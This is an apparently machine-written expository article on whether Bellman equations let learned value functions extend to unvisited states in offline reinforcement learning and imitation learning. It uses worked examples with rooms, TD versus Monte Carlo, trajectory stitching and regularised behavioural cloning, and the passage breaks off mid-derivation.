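# Whether Bellman constraints let a learned value function generalise to unvisited states in offline and imitation learning

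## Bellman equations, fixed datasets and three kinds of unvisited state

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to choose actions in sequence, where each action brings some reward and changes the situation in which the next choice arises. Many methods use a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. Programs learn value functions from experience, which covers only some of the situations that can occur. This gap matters most when the experience is a fixed dataset or a few expert demonstrations. The Bellman equation relates the value of each situation to the values of the situations that can follow it, so it is an obvious candidate for estimating values where data are sparse. Researchers disagree about how much it helps, partly because "unvisited" covers several different cases.

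### Values and the Bellman equation

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $T(s'|s,a)$ of reaching each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution over starting states, a reward $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The model also assumes that the learner sees the whole state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) presents this as a simplification of a more general problem where observations give only partial information about the state.

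A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about a third. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the policy, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from $s$ when the first action is $a$ and the policy chooses every later action.

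Splitting the return into its first reward and the rest gives the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^\pi(s')\big], \qquad V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

A building has rooms A, B and C in a row from west to east, and an exit G beyond C. Stepping from C into G earns a reward of 1 and ends the run; every other move earns 0. For a policy that always walks east, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of C is 1, the value of B is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, and the value of A is 0.81. The values of A and B are each computed from the value of the next room east, while the value of C comes directly from the reward.

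The optimal policy has an equation of its own, in which the best next action replaces the policy's average:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big].$$

Work on imitation often uses a third form, the soft Bellman equation. It describes an agent that usually picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q)$. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, write it as

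$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_{a}\exp Q(s,a), \qquad \pi(a|s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big).$$

The logarithm of the sum acts as a softened maximum. If two actions have Q-values of 2 and 1, the soft value of the state is about 2.31, a little above the larger Q-value, and the agent takes the better action about 73% of the time.

For a fixed policy and $\gamma$ below 1, exactly one function satisfies the Bellman equation at every state and action. Anyone who knows the environment can find that function by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the equation's right-hand side. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, restate the standard result that each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. The result requires the equation to hold everywhere, but a dataset supplies it only at the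 recorded states and actions.

### Four ways to fit a value function

The simplest way to store values is a table with one entry per state. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ positions and a robot's joint angles vary continuously, so for most problems no table is large enough, and a learner would see only a small fraction of its entries. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula, usually a neural network with weights $w$, that has far fewer parameters than there are states. The formula returns a value for any state, including unseen ones. Because all states share the same weights, updating the value of one state also changes the values of others.

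There are two basic rules for adjusting those weights, which Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, set side by side. Monte Carlo (MC) learning waits until a trajectory ends, computes the return $G_t$ that actually followed each state, and moves the estimate towards it:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big[G_t - \hat V(s_t)\big]\,\nabla_w \hat V(s_t).$$

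Temporal-difference (TD) learning looks only one step ahead and uses the current estimate for everything beyond:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big[r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)\big]\,\nabla_w \hat V(s_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size and $\nabla_w$ is the direction in weight space that raises the estimate fastest. Training an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate is called bootstrapping. With a table and a fixed dataset, MC finds the values that best fit the observed returns, whereas TD finds the values that would be exactly right if the environment were the Markov process that best explains the data. TD with a table converges to the true values faster than MC does. Penedones and colleagues stress that this guarantee no longer holds with a neural network.

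Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) and Bellman residual minimisation (BRM) apply the Bellman equation to a whole dataset $D$ of transitions $(s,a,r,s')$. In both, $a'$ is the action that the policy under evaluation would take at $s'$, whatever the recorded agent did there:

$$L_{\text{FQE}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \bar Q(s',a')\big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{BRM}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma Q(s',a')\big)^2.$$

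FQE and BRM differ in the bar over $Q$, which marks a frozen earlier copy. FQE adjusts only the left-hand value, then refreshes the copy and repeats. In the building, if all values start at zero, the first round of FQE sets the value of C to 1, the second sets B to 0.9, and the third sets A to 0.81. BRM adjusts both sides at once. If the estimate at A is too low for the estimate at B, BRM raises A and lowers B, since either change reduces the gap.

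The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation when a learned value function is substituted into it. The value error is the difference between the learned value and the true one. Only the value error measures whether a value function is right, but computing it requires the true values, which a learner with only a dataset does not have. The learner can compute the Bellman error at recorded transitions, at least in sampled form, so researchers commonly use it in place of the value error.

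### Fixed datasets and cloned experts

Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy or a value function from a fixed dataset with no further interaction. Levine and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where hospitals have records of what doctors did and what followed, but researchers cannot test a half-trained policy by letting it choose drugs for patients. The policy that produced the recorded actions, here the doctors' own, is called the behaviour policy. To improve on it, a learner must estimate what would have happened under different actions, and the records may not support those estimates. Distributional shift means training on one distribution of states and actions and then relying on the result under another.

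Imitation learning starts from an expert's demonstrations, which usually contain states and actions but no rewards. The simplest method, behavioural cloning (BC), treats the problem as supervised learning and minimises $-\sum \log \pi(a|s)$ over the demonstrated pairs. BC does not explicitly learn a value function, but under the soft form of the Bellman equation, the policy network's scores for each action can serve as Q-values. The network exponentiates and normalises these scores to get probabilities, so it has the same form as a policy proportional to $\exp(Q)$. BC alone does not connect the scores to the environment's dynamics, because its loss contains no next state.

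A cloned policy also has a problem that ordinary classifiers do not, because its output affects its next input. Suppose the expert always walked A, B, C, G, and the clone, on reaching B, wrongly turns south into a side room. No demonstration covers that room, so the clone's next action there is a guess, which may take it even further from the demonstrated states. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bound. If the clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the states that the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1, its total cost over $T$ steps exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\epsilon$. The bound is quadratic in $T$ because the first mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps, with probability about $\epsilon$ at each, and can raise the cost of up to $T$ remaining steps. For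 a task of 200 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 40, whereas 200 independent predictions would contain an average of 0.2 mistakes. On some problems, a clone does perform this badly.

Ross and colleagues propose DAgger as a remedy. The learner acts, the expert labels the states it reached with the actions it should have taken, and the learner retrains on the enlarged dataset. The excess cost then grows as $uT\epsilon$, plus a constant, where $u$ is the largest increase in total cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. $u$ is small when the expert can recover quickly. However, DAgger needs an expert who can label new states during training, and a fixed dataset doesn't provide one.

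*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the quadratic growth is avoidable for a deterministic expert when the learner minimises the log loss, uses the same parameters at every time step and searches a policy class that contains the expert. The shortfall then grows linearly with the length of the task, or does not grow if the total reward has a fixed upper limit. In the paper's experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game, with rewards scaled to remove the effect of length, the shortfall did not grow. For stochastic experts, quadratic growth can still be unavoidable.

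Imitation is harder when actions are continuous. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a smooth, deterministic imitator's error in execution can be exponentially larger, in the length of the task, than its error on the expert's own states. This holds even in systems where small disturbances die out by themselves, and for every algorithm that learns from expert data alone, including offline reinforcement learning, so adding a value function does not avoid the problem. Less simple policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, do help, as do demonstrations that spread widely enough over the states. The proof uses two possible environments that the learner cannot tell apart from the demonstrations, and shows that a policy that imitates the expert well enough in both will become unstable in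 one of them. The argument depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics, which is why transitions from outside the demonstrations could matter so much.

The difficulty persists in practice. *Physical AI*, an October 2026 survey of robot learning, counts it among the limits common to all variants of cloning, noting that training covers the demonstrated states but not those that arise from the policy's own errors.

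### Off-demonstration, edge and absent states

Now extend the building southwards. Room D lies south of B, E lies south of C, and F lies south of the exit G. The expert's demonstrations all run A, B, C, G. A second person, with no particular goal, also left a record. Starting in D, this wanderer once walked north into B, and on another occasion walked east into E, where the recording stopped. Nobody ever went into F. The policy under evaluation walks east in the top row and north in the bottom row, and the discount factor is still 0.9. If the rewards are known, the data supply five equations:

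$$\begin{aligned}
Q(C,\text{east}) &= 1\\
Q(B,\text{east}) &= 0.9\,Q(C,\text{east})\\
Q(A,\text{east}) &= 0.9\,Q(B,\text{east})\\
Q(D,\text{north}) &= 0.9\,Q(B,\text{east})\\
Q(D,\text{east}) &= 0.9\,Q(E,\text{north})
\end{aligned}$$

The expert never entered D, E or F, yet the three rooms stand in quite different relations to this list.

| Kind of state | Room | Has its own equation | Appears in another state's equation |
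|---|---|---|---|
| Off-demonstration | D | Yes | Possibly, if someone walked into it |
| Edge | E | No | Yes |
| Absent | F | No | No |

D is an off-demonstration state, meaning that the expert never visited it but other transition data cover it. Walking north from D leads to B, whose value the demonstrations determine, so the Bellman equation gives $Q(D,\text{north}) = 0.81$. In imitation learning, the data don't include rewards, so the equation's reward term is unknown and the learner must assume something about it before solving for the value.

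E is an edge state. It appears in the data only as a next state, so $Q(E,\text{north})$ is an unknown in D's equation for walking east, but no equation has it on the left. $Q(E,\text{north})$ is 0.9 if a door leads north from E to C, and 0 if a wall stands there and the policy pushes against it forever. The recorded transitions are the same in both cases, so they don't determine the value. The exit G also appears only as a next state, but its value is known because the run ends there and anything that follows is worth 0 by definition.

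A state can have recorded exits and still be an edge state. If the wanderer had gone back west from E to D, the data would contain an equation for $Q(E,\text{west})$ but not for $Q(E,\text{north})$, which the policy needs. Offline datasets often have such gaps. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when the data consist of trajectories from one behaviour policy, the Bellman update never queries a state from outside the data distribution, but it does query actions that the behaviour policy did not take.

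Cutting trajectories short produces states with no recorded exits. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) study learners that extend a dataset with simulated runs of a few steps, each starting from a recorded state. Some states can be reached only on the last step of a run, so they enter the training data as next states but never as the start of a transition. The learner therefore uses their values as targets without ever correcting them, which Sims and colleagues call "bootstrapping from the void".

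F is an absent state. It appears on neither side of any Bellman equation from the dataset, so any value for it is compatible with the data. A network will still output a value for F, and that value matters once a deployed policy reaches F or must choose whether to go there.

These labels depend on the dataset and the policy as well as on the building. If the dataset included one more step, from E north to C, E would be an off-demonstration state. Without the wanderer's record, D, E and F would all be absent, as they are for a learner that has only the expert's demonstrations.

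The claim that a value function "generalises to unvisited states" can therefore mean three things. For D, it means the learner has solved an equation already in the data, which even a table can do. For E, it means the learner has correctly estimated a value that has no equation in the data, and an error there would pass into $Q(D,\text{east})$, the value of walking east from D. For F, it means the learner has extended a pattern to a state where the recorded equations offer no check on the result.

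Researchers hold three views about where correct values at such states come from. The first is that the Bellman constraint propagates value along the environment's dynamics, from states with known outcomes to the states that lead to them, and so joins parts of trajectories that no single run combined. The second is that an incomplete dataset leaves the values undetermined, because many different value functions satisfy every equation it contains. The third is that generalisation comes from the function approximator, which extends values from visited states to unvisited ones according to its structure and training.

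## The view that Bellman consistency carries value along the dynamics

The case for this view is strongest when the rewards are known and each state's value is stored separately in a table. The learner then cannot infer a state's value from its resemblance to other states, so if information from one trajectory changes the value of a state on another, the change must come through the Bellman equation.

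Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, illustrated the idea with a board game. A player knows from long experience that a certain position leads to a loss 90% of the time. In one game, a position the player has never seen before leads to this bad one, but the player happens to win. A method that learns only from final outcomes associates the new position with winning, because its only recorded result is a win. A TD method instead rates the new position as bad, using the value of the bad position that followed it. This estimate is better because it draws on many games rather than one.

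### Eight episodes and two answers

In a standard textbook example of the same idea, an observer records eight episodes of an unknown process with two states, A and B, and no discounting. One episode starts in A, moves to B with reward 0, and ends with reward 0. The other seven start in B and end immediately, six with reward 1 and one with reward 0.

Six of the eight visits to B earned a reward of 1, so Monte Carlo and TD both value B at 3/4, but their values for A differ. Monte Carlo averages the returns that followed A, and the only one was 0, so $V(A) = 0$. Batch TD, which repeats the TD updates over the same dataset until the values stop changing, gives $V(A) = 0 + V(B) = 3/4$.

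The values stop changing when the updates at each state sum to zero. At that point, the value of a state equals the average of $r + \gamma V(s')$ over the recorded departures from it. Grouping the departures by where they led gives

$$V(s) = \hat r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \frac{n(s,s')}{n(s)}\,V(s'),$$

where $n(s)$ counts the departures from $s$, $n(s,s')$ counts those that led to $s'$, and $\hat r(s)$ is their average reward. This is the Bellman equation of an environment whose transition probabilities equal the recorded frequencies. No other transition probabilities make the recorded data more likely, so batch TD finds the exact values of the most likely Markov model. It does this without building the model. A full table of transition probabilities for $n$ states has about $n^2$ entries, whereas TD stores only $n$ values.

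The Monte Carlo estimate fits the recorded data better because it predicts the one return from A exactly. The TD estimate should predict future episodes better if the process is Markov, because what happens after B then cannot depend on whether the episode came through A. If it does depend on that, the TD estimate for A can stay wrong however many episodes the observer collects.

### Joining two episodes

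When the learner can choose actions, the same mechanism allows stitching, combining parts of different trajectories into behaviour or value estimates that no single trajectory showed. For example, suppose one episode goes from $s$ to $w$ and then to a dead end, with no reward. Another goes from $u$ to $w$ and then to a goal, with a reward of 1 on leaving $w$. The episodes take different actions at $w$, the only two available there, and the discount factor is 0.9.

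| Method | Value of $w$ | Value of $s$ | Value of $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| TD evaluation of the mixed behaviour | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Q-learning | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Monte Carlo gives $s$ a value of 0 because the only episode from $s$ earned nothing. Evaluation of the mixed behaviour treats the two episodes as coming from one agent that takes each exit from $w$ half the time, so $w$ is worth 0.5 and $s$ is worth $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. Q-learning is a TD method whose target uses the best next action, as in the optimal Bellman equation. The best action at $w$ is to take the exit to the goal, so $w$ is worth 1 and $s$ is worth 0.9. This is the correct value for an agent that walks from $s$ through $w$ to the goal, although no episode in the data follows that path.

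The 0.45 figure reflects how often each action happens to occur in the data. *Reducing Sampling Error in Batch Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) treats this as a source of error in evaluating a particular policy, and corrects it by reweighting the updates that follow each action. If the policy took the exit to the goal 80% of the time, ordinary batch TD would still value $w$ at 0.5, while the reweighted version would give 0.8 for $w$ and 0.72 for $s$. The correction reduced mean squared error on all three of the paper's test tasks.

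Q-learning gives $s$ a higher value only because the agent can choose which exit to take from $w$. If the same action at $w$ had led once to the goal and once to the dead end, the difference would have been due to chance, and Q-learning would also value $s$ at 0.45.

Both $s$ and $w$ appear in the data, and only the route from $s$ to the goal is new. The off-demonstration room D in the building is similar. The wanderer's walk from D stopped in B, so the data contain no complete return from D for Monte Carlo to fit. D's value of 0.81 comes from the Bellman equation alone.

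### How much pooling is worth

These small examples are designed to favour TD. In *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, Cheikhi and Russo (2023) quantified the benefit more generally, for a finite number of states, a table of values and many independent trajectories. They found that it depends on how much trajectories from different starting points pass through the same later states.

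One illustration is a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page. Visitors see one version at random, some click through to a shared checkout page, and some of those buy. Monte Carlo estimates each version's value from the purchases of its own visitors. TD multiplies the version's own click rate by the purchase rate at the checkout, which it estimates from the visitors to all 100 versions.

To measure this sharing, Cheikhi and Russo define a coupling coefficient $C(s,s')$, which is the share of all visits to $s'$ that come after a visit to $s$. In the shop, about one checkout visit in 100 comes from any given version, so the coefficient is 0.01. They then average it over the states that can follow $s$, including $s$ itself:

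$$C(s) = \sum_{s'} \mu_s(s')\,C(s,s'), \qquad \mu_s(s') \propto \mathbb{E}\big[\text{visits to } s' \,|\, \text{start at } s\big] \times \mathrm{Var}\big[r + V(s'')\,|\,s'\big],$$

where $s''$ is the state after $s'$. The weights $\mu_s$ sum to 1 and are largest for states that are both common after $s$ and unpredictable in what follows. Cheikhi and Russo call $C(s)$ the inverse trajectory pooling coefficient, and prove that the ratio of TD's mean squared error to Monte Carlo's approaches exactly $C(s)$ as the dataset grows.

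Suppose one in ten visitors to each version clicks, and one in ten of those buys. The formula then puts 1/11 of the weight on the page version, whose coefficient with itself is 1, and 10/11 on the checkout, whose coefficient is 0.01. This gives $C = 1/11 + (10/11) \times 0.01 = 0.1$, so TD's mean squared error is a tenth of Monte Carlo's. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from estimating the version's own click rate, which data from the other versions can't improve.

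The benefit is often larger for the difference between two values, which an agent needs when it chooses between actions. In the stitching example, $s$ and $u$ both lead straight to $w$ with no reward, so their values must be equal. TD gives them equal values even if its estimate for $w$ is badly wrong, because the same error enters both and cancels in the difference, whereas the Monte Carlo estimates differ by 0.9.

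Cheikhi and Russo define the trajectory crossing time of two states as the expected number of steps before a trajectory from one reaches a state that a trajectory from the other has also visited, when the two random trajectories are paired to cross as early as possible. They prove an upper bound on TD's error in estimating the difference between the two states' values, and this bound grows with the crossing time. Monte Carlo's error grows with the length of the whole trajectory, at least when no trajectory visits both states.

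They also simulated a process with five states at each step, random transitions and runs of 120 steps. With 2,000 trajectories, TD's mean squared error was about 5 times smaller than Monte Carlo's for a single value and up to 100 times smaller for the difference between two values. Monte Carlo's error in the difference grew in proportion to the length of the runs, while TD's stayed constant.

If trajectories from different starting points never meet before the end, $C(s)$ is 1 and the two methods give identical estimates. In another simulation, with 20-step runs, Cheikhi and Russo varied the step at which the trajectories merged. TD's advantage shrank as the trajectories merged later, and disappeared when they merged only at the end.

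The designer's choice of state description can also remove the benefit. If the shop's records label each checkout visit with the page version that led to it, there are 100 separate checkout states and nothing to pool. Removing the label restores the pooling, but TD's estimates will be biased if the page version affects whether people buy. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how a learned representation should balance these risks.

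Their theorems assume that every state has some chance of appearing in the dataset, so they show how much other trajectories can help where data are scarce, but do not cover states absent from the dataset. Scarce data may still be enough for an off-demonstration state such as D, provided that the recorded steps lead to states whose values are well established.

### Recovering the dynamics from Q-values

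If value travels along transitions, a finished value function should contain some trace of those transitions. Adamczyk, in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, shows how to extract it in the simplest case. When each action has a single certain outcome, the Bellman equation rearranges to

$$V(s') = \frac{V(s) - r(s,a)}{\gamma},$$

where $a$ is the action that the policy takes in $s$. The right-hand side gives the value that the next state must have, and the next state is whichever one has it. This works only if no two states share a value.

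The building fails that test. Rooms A and D are both three steps from the exit, so both have a value of 0.81. From B, walking west leads to A and walking south leads to D, but both actions have a Q-value of $0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$. The Q-values alone therefore do not determine which door leads to which room.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, address this ambiguity by using values for several reward functions at once. Such values exist for agents that learn to reach many different goals in the same environment. If the reward for goal $g$ depends on the state entered, the Bellman equation is

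$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\big[r_g(s') + \gamma V_g(s')\big].$$

If the Q-values, policies and rewards are known, the only unknowns in the Bellman equations are the transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$. Each goal adds one linear equation in those unknowns, so enough different goals determine them.

The number of goals needed depends on the environment. Letcher and colleagues prove that if the environment has finitely many states and no randomness, one goal is enough for almost every reward function, because exact ties like the one between A and D are rare. A reward of 0.01 for entering D would break that tie by raising $Q(B,\text{south})$ to 0.739 while $Q(B,\text{west})$ stayed at 0.729.

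Random transitions require more goals. A guaranteed step to a state worth 0.5 has the same expected value as a coin toss between states worth 0 and 1, so one set of values cannot distinguish them. In a finite environment with arbitrary randomness, having as many goals as states is enough for almost every choice of rewards. If each action has at most $N$ possible next states and the observer knows which they are, $N-1$ goals are enough. Under a single reward function, even the Q-values of every policy at every discount factor can leave the transitions ambiguous. Letcher and colleagues construct environments where this happens for any number of states from four upwards.

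The Q-values also need to be accurate. In the deterministic case with one goal, let $\Delta$ be the smallest difference in the bracketed quantity $r_g + \gamma V_g$ between any two states, and let $m$ be the number of actions. The proof guarantees exact recovery if every Q-value is within $\Delta/(2(1+\gamma m))$ of its true value. With $\Delta = 0.01$, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, this tolerance is about 0.001.

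In practice, recovery worked under much looser conditions. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions, then fitted a model of the arm's movements to the agents' Q-values. The model's normalised squared error was about 0.0001. Policies trained entirely inside the recovered model were close to optimal on new goals, including reaching a particular joint velocity, although the original rewards depended only on position.

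The Q-values were much less accurate, with a normalised error of 0.57. This is probably because the fitting procedure searches for transitions that make neighbouring Q-values consistent, and Q-values can be consistent even when their overall level is wrong. If so, a value function can encode the dynamics and still have a large error.

These agents gathered their own experience, so the experiment does not test learning from a fixed dataset. If a transition is missing from the data, recovering it from the Q-values would only reproduce the learner's guess. For example, a learned $Q(E,\text{north})$ of 0.9 would imply a door from the edge room E to C whether or not one exists.

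### Trajectories that rarely meet

The stitching example worked because both episodes passed through exactly the same state $w$. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) calls this exact stitching and points out that episodes rarely share a state outside small tabular problems. The paper compares an ant crawling on a sheet of paper with a fly in an empty room. The ant often crosses its own path, but the fly hardly ever does because it can move in three dimensions.

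The number of states grows quickly even in simple discrete environments. In the block-moving puzzle that Bortkiewicz and colleagues use to test stitching with neural networks, three blocks on a four-by-four grid can be arranged in 560 ways, and eight blocks on a five-by-five grid in more than a million. Camera images and sets of joint angles can take so many values that two recordings may never match exactly.

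Suppose $w$ is a position in a corridor, and the episode from $s$ passes through it at 2.00 metres while the episode from $u$ passes through at 2.01 metres. In a table with a separate entry for every recorded position, these are unrelated states. The only recorded path from 2.00 metres leads to the dead end, so TD and Q-learning both value $s$ at 0, as Monte Carlo does.

Rounding positions to the nearest ten centimetres would merge the two points and bring back Q-learning's value of 0.9. It would do the same if a wall separated them, and 0.9 would then be wrong. A neural network can have a similar effect by giving nearby positions similar values. The assumption that the two points are alike comes from the representation or the network. The Bellman equation then carries the resulting value back to $s$, along with any error in it.

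## The same view in imitation learning, where a Bellman penalty is added to cloning

The examples so far assumed known rewards. In imitation learning the rewards are unknown, so several methods assume that they are zero, or close to zero, away from the demonstrations. These methods clone the expert's actions at the states the expert visited, and add a penalty for violating the Bellman equation under that assumption. The penalty is meant to make the policy return to the demonstrated states whenever it strays from them.

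### What cloning leaves undetermined

Under the soft form of the Bellman equation, behavioural cloning fits a Q-function by minimising

$$L_{\text{BC}} = -\sum_{D_{\text{demo}}} \log \pi(a|s) = -\sum_{D_{\text{demo}}} \big[Q(s,a) - V(s)\big].$$

$V(s)$ depends only on the Q-values at $s$, so each term of the loss involves a single demonstrated state. In a table, the Q-values for unvisited states keep their initial values throughout training. A neural network's Q-values at those states do change, but they don't affect the loss. Reddy and colleagues therefore describe the cloned Q-values at unvisited states as arbitrary.

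Even at the demonstrated states, cloning fits only the differences between the Q-values of actions in the same state. Q-values of 5 and 0 give the expert's action a probability of 99.3%, and so do Q-values of 105 and 100. A cloned Q-function therefore can't be used to reliably compare one state with another, which an agent would need to do to find its way back to the demonstrated states. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014) similarly criticise supervised imitation in general for generalising poorly to regions missing from the expert's data because it ignores the dynamics.

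### The reward implied by a Q-function

Rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives the reward that would make a given Q-function correct:

$$R_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big].$$

Every Q-function has exactly one such implied reward. If the reward can be anything, the Bellman equation rules out no Q-function, because even random Q-values are correct for some reward function. The equation becomes a constraint only when the designer restricts the reward, usually by penalising the size of $R_Q$ wherever the learner has transition data.

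Suppose a car has slid off the road onto the verge. The action "back" returns it to the road, a demonstrated state with a value of 10, and "away" takes it into a field worth 0. The discount factor is 0.9. A cloned network might happen to output Q-values of 1 for "back" and 3 for "away", in which case the car drives into the field 88% of the time. The implied rewards are then $1 - 0.9 \times 10 = -8$ and $3 - 0 = 3$, and their squares add up to 73. Both implied rewards are zero only if

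$$Q(\text{verge},\text{back}) = 0.9 \times 10 = 9, \qquad Q(\text{verge},\text{away}) = 0.9 \times 0 = 0.$$

The car now returns to the road with a probability of 99.99%, although no demonstration includes the verge. The verge has a value of about 9, so an action that leads to it from further out has a Q-value of about 8.1. Values fall with distance from the road, and these differences guide the car back over several steps.

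This depends on the field's value. If the field is an edge state and the network values it at 15, then $Q(\text{verge},\text{away}) = 13.5$ also has an implied reward of zero, and the car almost always drives away from the road. Even without rewards, the field is worth more than 0 under the soft equation, which assigns value to having a choice of actions. If the field has two actions and both leave the car where it is, then $V = \log 2 + 0.9V$, so $V = 6.9$. The car would still return with a probability of 94%.

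The learner usually has only one recorded next state for each action, so it penalises the sampled gap $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$ in place of $R_Q$. The two can differ when transitions are random. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to states worth 0 and 10. A Q-value of 4.5 has an implied reward of zero, but the sampled gaps are 4.5 and −4.5, with a mean square of 20.25. The learner can reduce this further only by moving the two states' estimated values closer together, even if their true values differ.

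### From a classifier to a soft Q-function

An early version of the penalty appears in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning* (2014), also by Piot, Geist and Pietquin. Their classifier gives each action a score $q(s,a)$ and picks the action with the highest score. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{N_E}\sum_{i=1}^{N_E}\Big(\max_a\big[q(s_i,a)+\ell_i(a)\big]-q(s_i,a_i)\Big) + \frac{\lambda}{N_P}\sum_{j=1}^{N_P}\Big|q(s_j,a_j)-\gamma\max_a q(s'_j,a)\Big|,$$

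where $\ell_i(a)$ is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for any other. The sum over the $N_E$ expert decisions is zero only if the expert's action outscores every alternative by at least 1. The sum over $N_P$ transitions, which can come from any source, penalises the implied reward. It uses the ordinary maximum because the method treats $q$ as the Q-function of an optimal expert. Piot and colleagues chose an absolute value because they expected the true reward to be sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere.

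Setting $\lambda$ to 0 removes the penalty and leaves an ordinary classifier. Piot and colleagues tested the classifier with and without the penalty on a simulated three-lane highway with 729 states and five actions. They measured how much of the expert's value each learner lost, starting from states drawn uniformly at random, so states outside the demonstrations counted too. With the expert's transitions alone, the penalty gave a small improvement. The improvement became large when they added 100 ten-step runs of a random policy, although these 1,000 transitions could cover at most 27% of the state-action pairs. Results on 100 randomly generated MDPs followed the same pattern. All the data came from a fixed batch, so the experiment tested learning at states outside the demonstrations, like room D, without further interaction.

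Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, added the soft Bellman equation to cloning for a different purpose, to infer a person's mistaken beliefs about the dynamics, such as a game player's underestimate of gravity. The rewards were known, and the method learned the Q-function and the transitions the person expected. It maximises the likelihood of the person's actions, subject to a soft Bellman error of zero at every state and action. Because they could not check this constraint at infinitely many states, they instead penalised the squared error at states and actions sampled from runs of a random policy.

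Knowing the rewards was not enough to identify a person's beliefs, because their actions on a single task are equally consistent with many beliefs, including the belief that every action leads straight to the goal. The method also needed either several tasks with different rewards or an assumption that the person's beliefs were close to the truth.

In *SQIL*, the following year, the same researchers applied the idea to imitation. The dynamics now come from real transitions, and the assumed reward is zero. Their regularised behavioural cloning minimises

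$$L_{\text{RBC}} = -\sum_{D_{\text{demo}}}\log\pi(a|s) + \lambda\sum_{D_{\text{demo}}\cup D_{\text{samp}}}\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')\big)^2.$$

$D_{\text{samp}}$ contains transitions that the imitator collects by acting in the environment during training, so the method is interactive, unlike the fixed-batch version of Piot and colleagues. The imitator never queries the expert or observes a reward.

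The two parts of the loss together give demonstrated states high values. Cloning requires the expert's action to have a higher Q-value than its alternatives. If the implied reward is close to zero, that difference must come from the next states, so training raises the values of states along the demonstrations relative to the states that other actions lead to. The penalty on the imitator's own transitions then extends those values to states near the demonstrations.

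Since $\log\pi(a|s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, an implied reward of zero also means that $\log\pi(a|s) = \gamma V(s') - V(s)$ when the next state $s'$ is certain. An action's log-probability is then the discounted value of the next state minus the value of the current state. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives a penalty of this kind for language models. It describes inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, as maximum likelihood plus a temporal-difference term that depends on the dynamics.

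### From a penalty to rewards of 1 and 0

A small change to regularised cloning turns it into ordinary reinforcement learning with made-up rewards. Consider a demonstration $s_0, a_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, and write $\delta_t = Q(s_t,a_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1})$ for the sampled implied reward at step $t$. The cloning term at that step splits into two parts:

$$-\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\big] = -\delta_t + \big[V(s_t)-\gamma V(s_{t+1})\big].$$

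If $\gamma = 1$, the bracketed differences on the right telescope when added over the demonstration. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only $V(s_0) - V(s_T)$ remains. The demonstration ends in an absorbing state, one that the agent never leaves, and the designer sets its value in advance, so $V(s_T)$ is a constant. Reddy and colleagues then subtract $V(s_0)$ from the loss to cancel the other term. What remains at each demonstrated step is $-\delta_t$ and the penalty:

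$$\lambda\delta_t^2 - \delta_t = \lambda\Big(\delta_t - \frac{1}{2\lambda}\Big)^2 - \frac{1}{4\lambda}.$$

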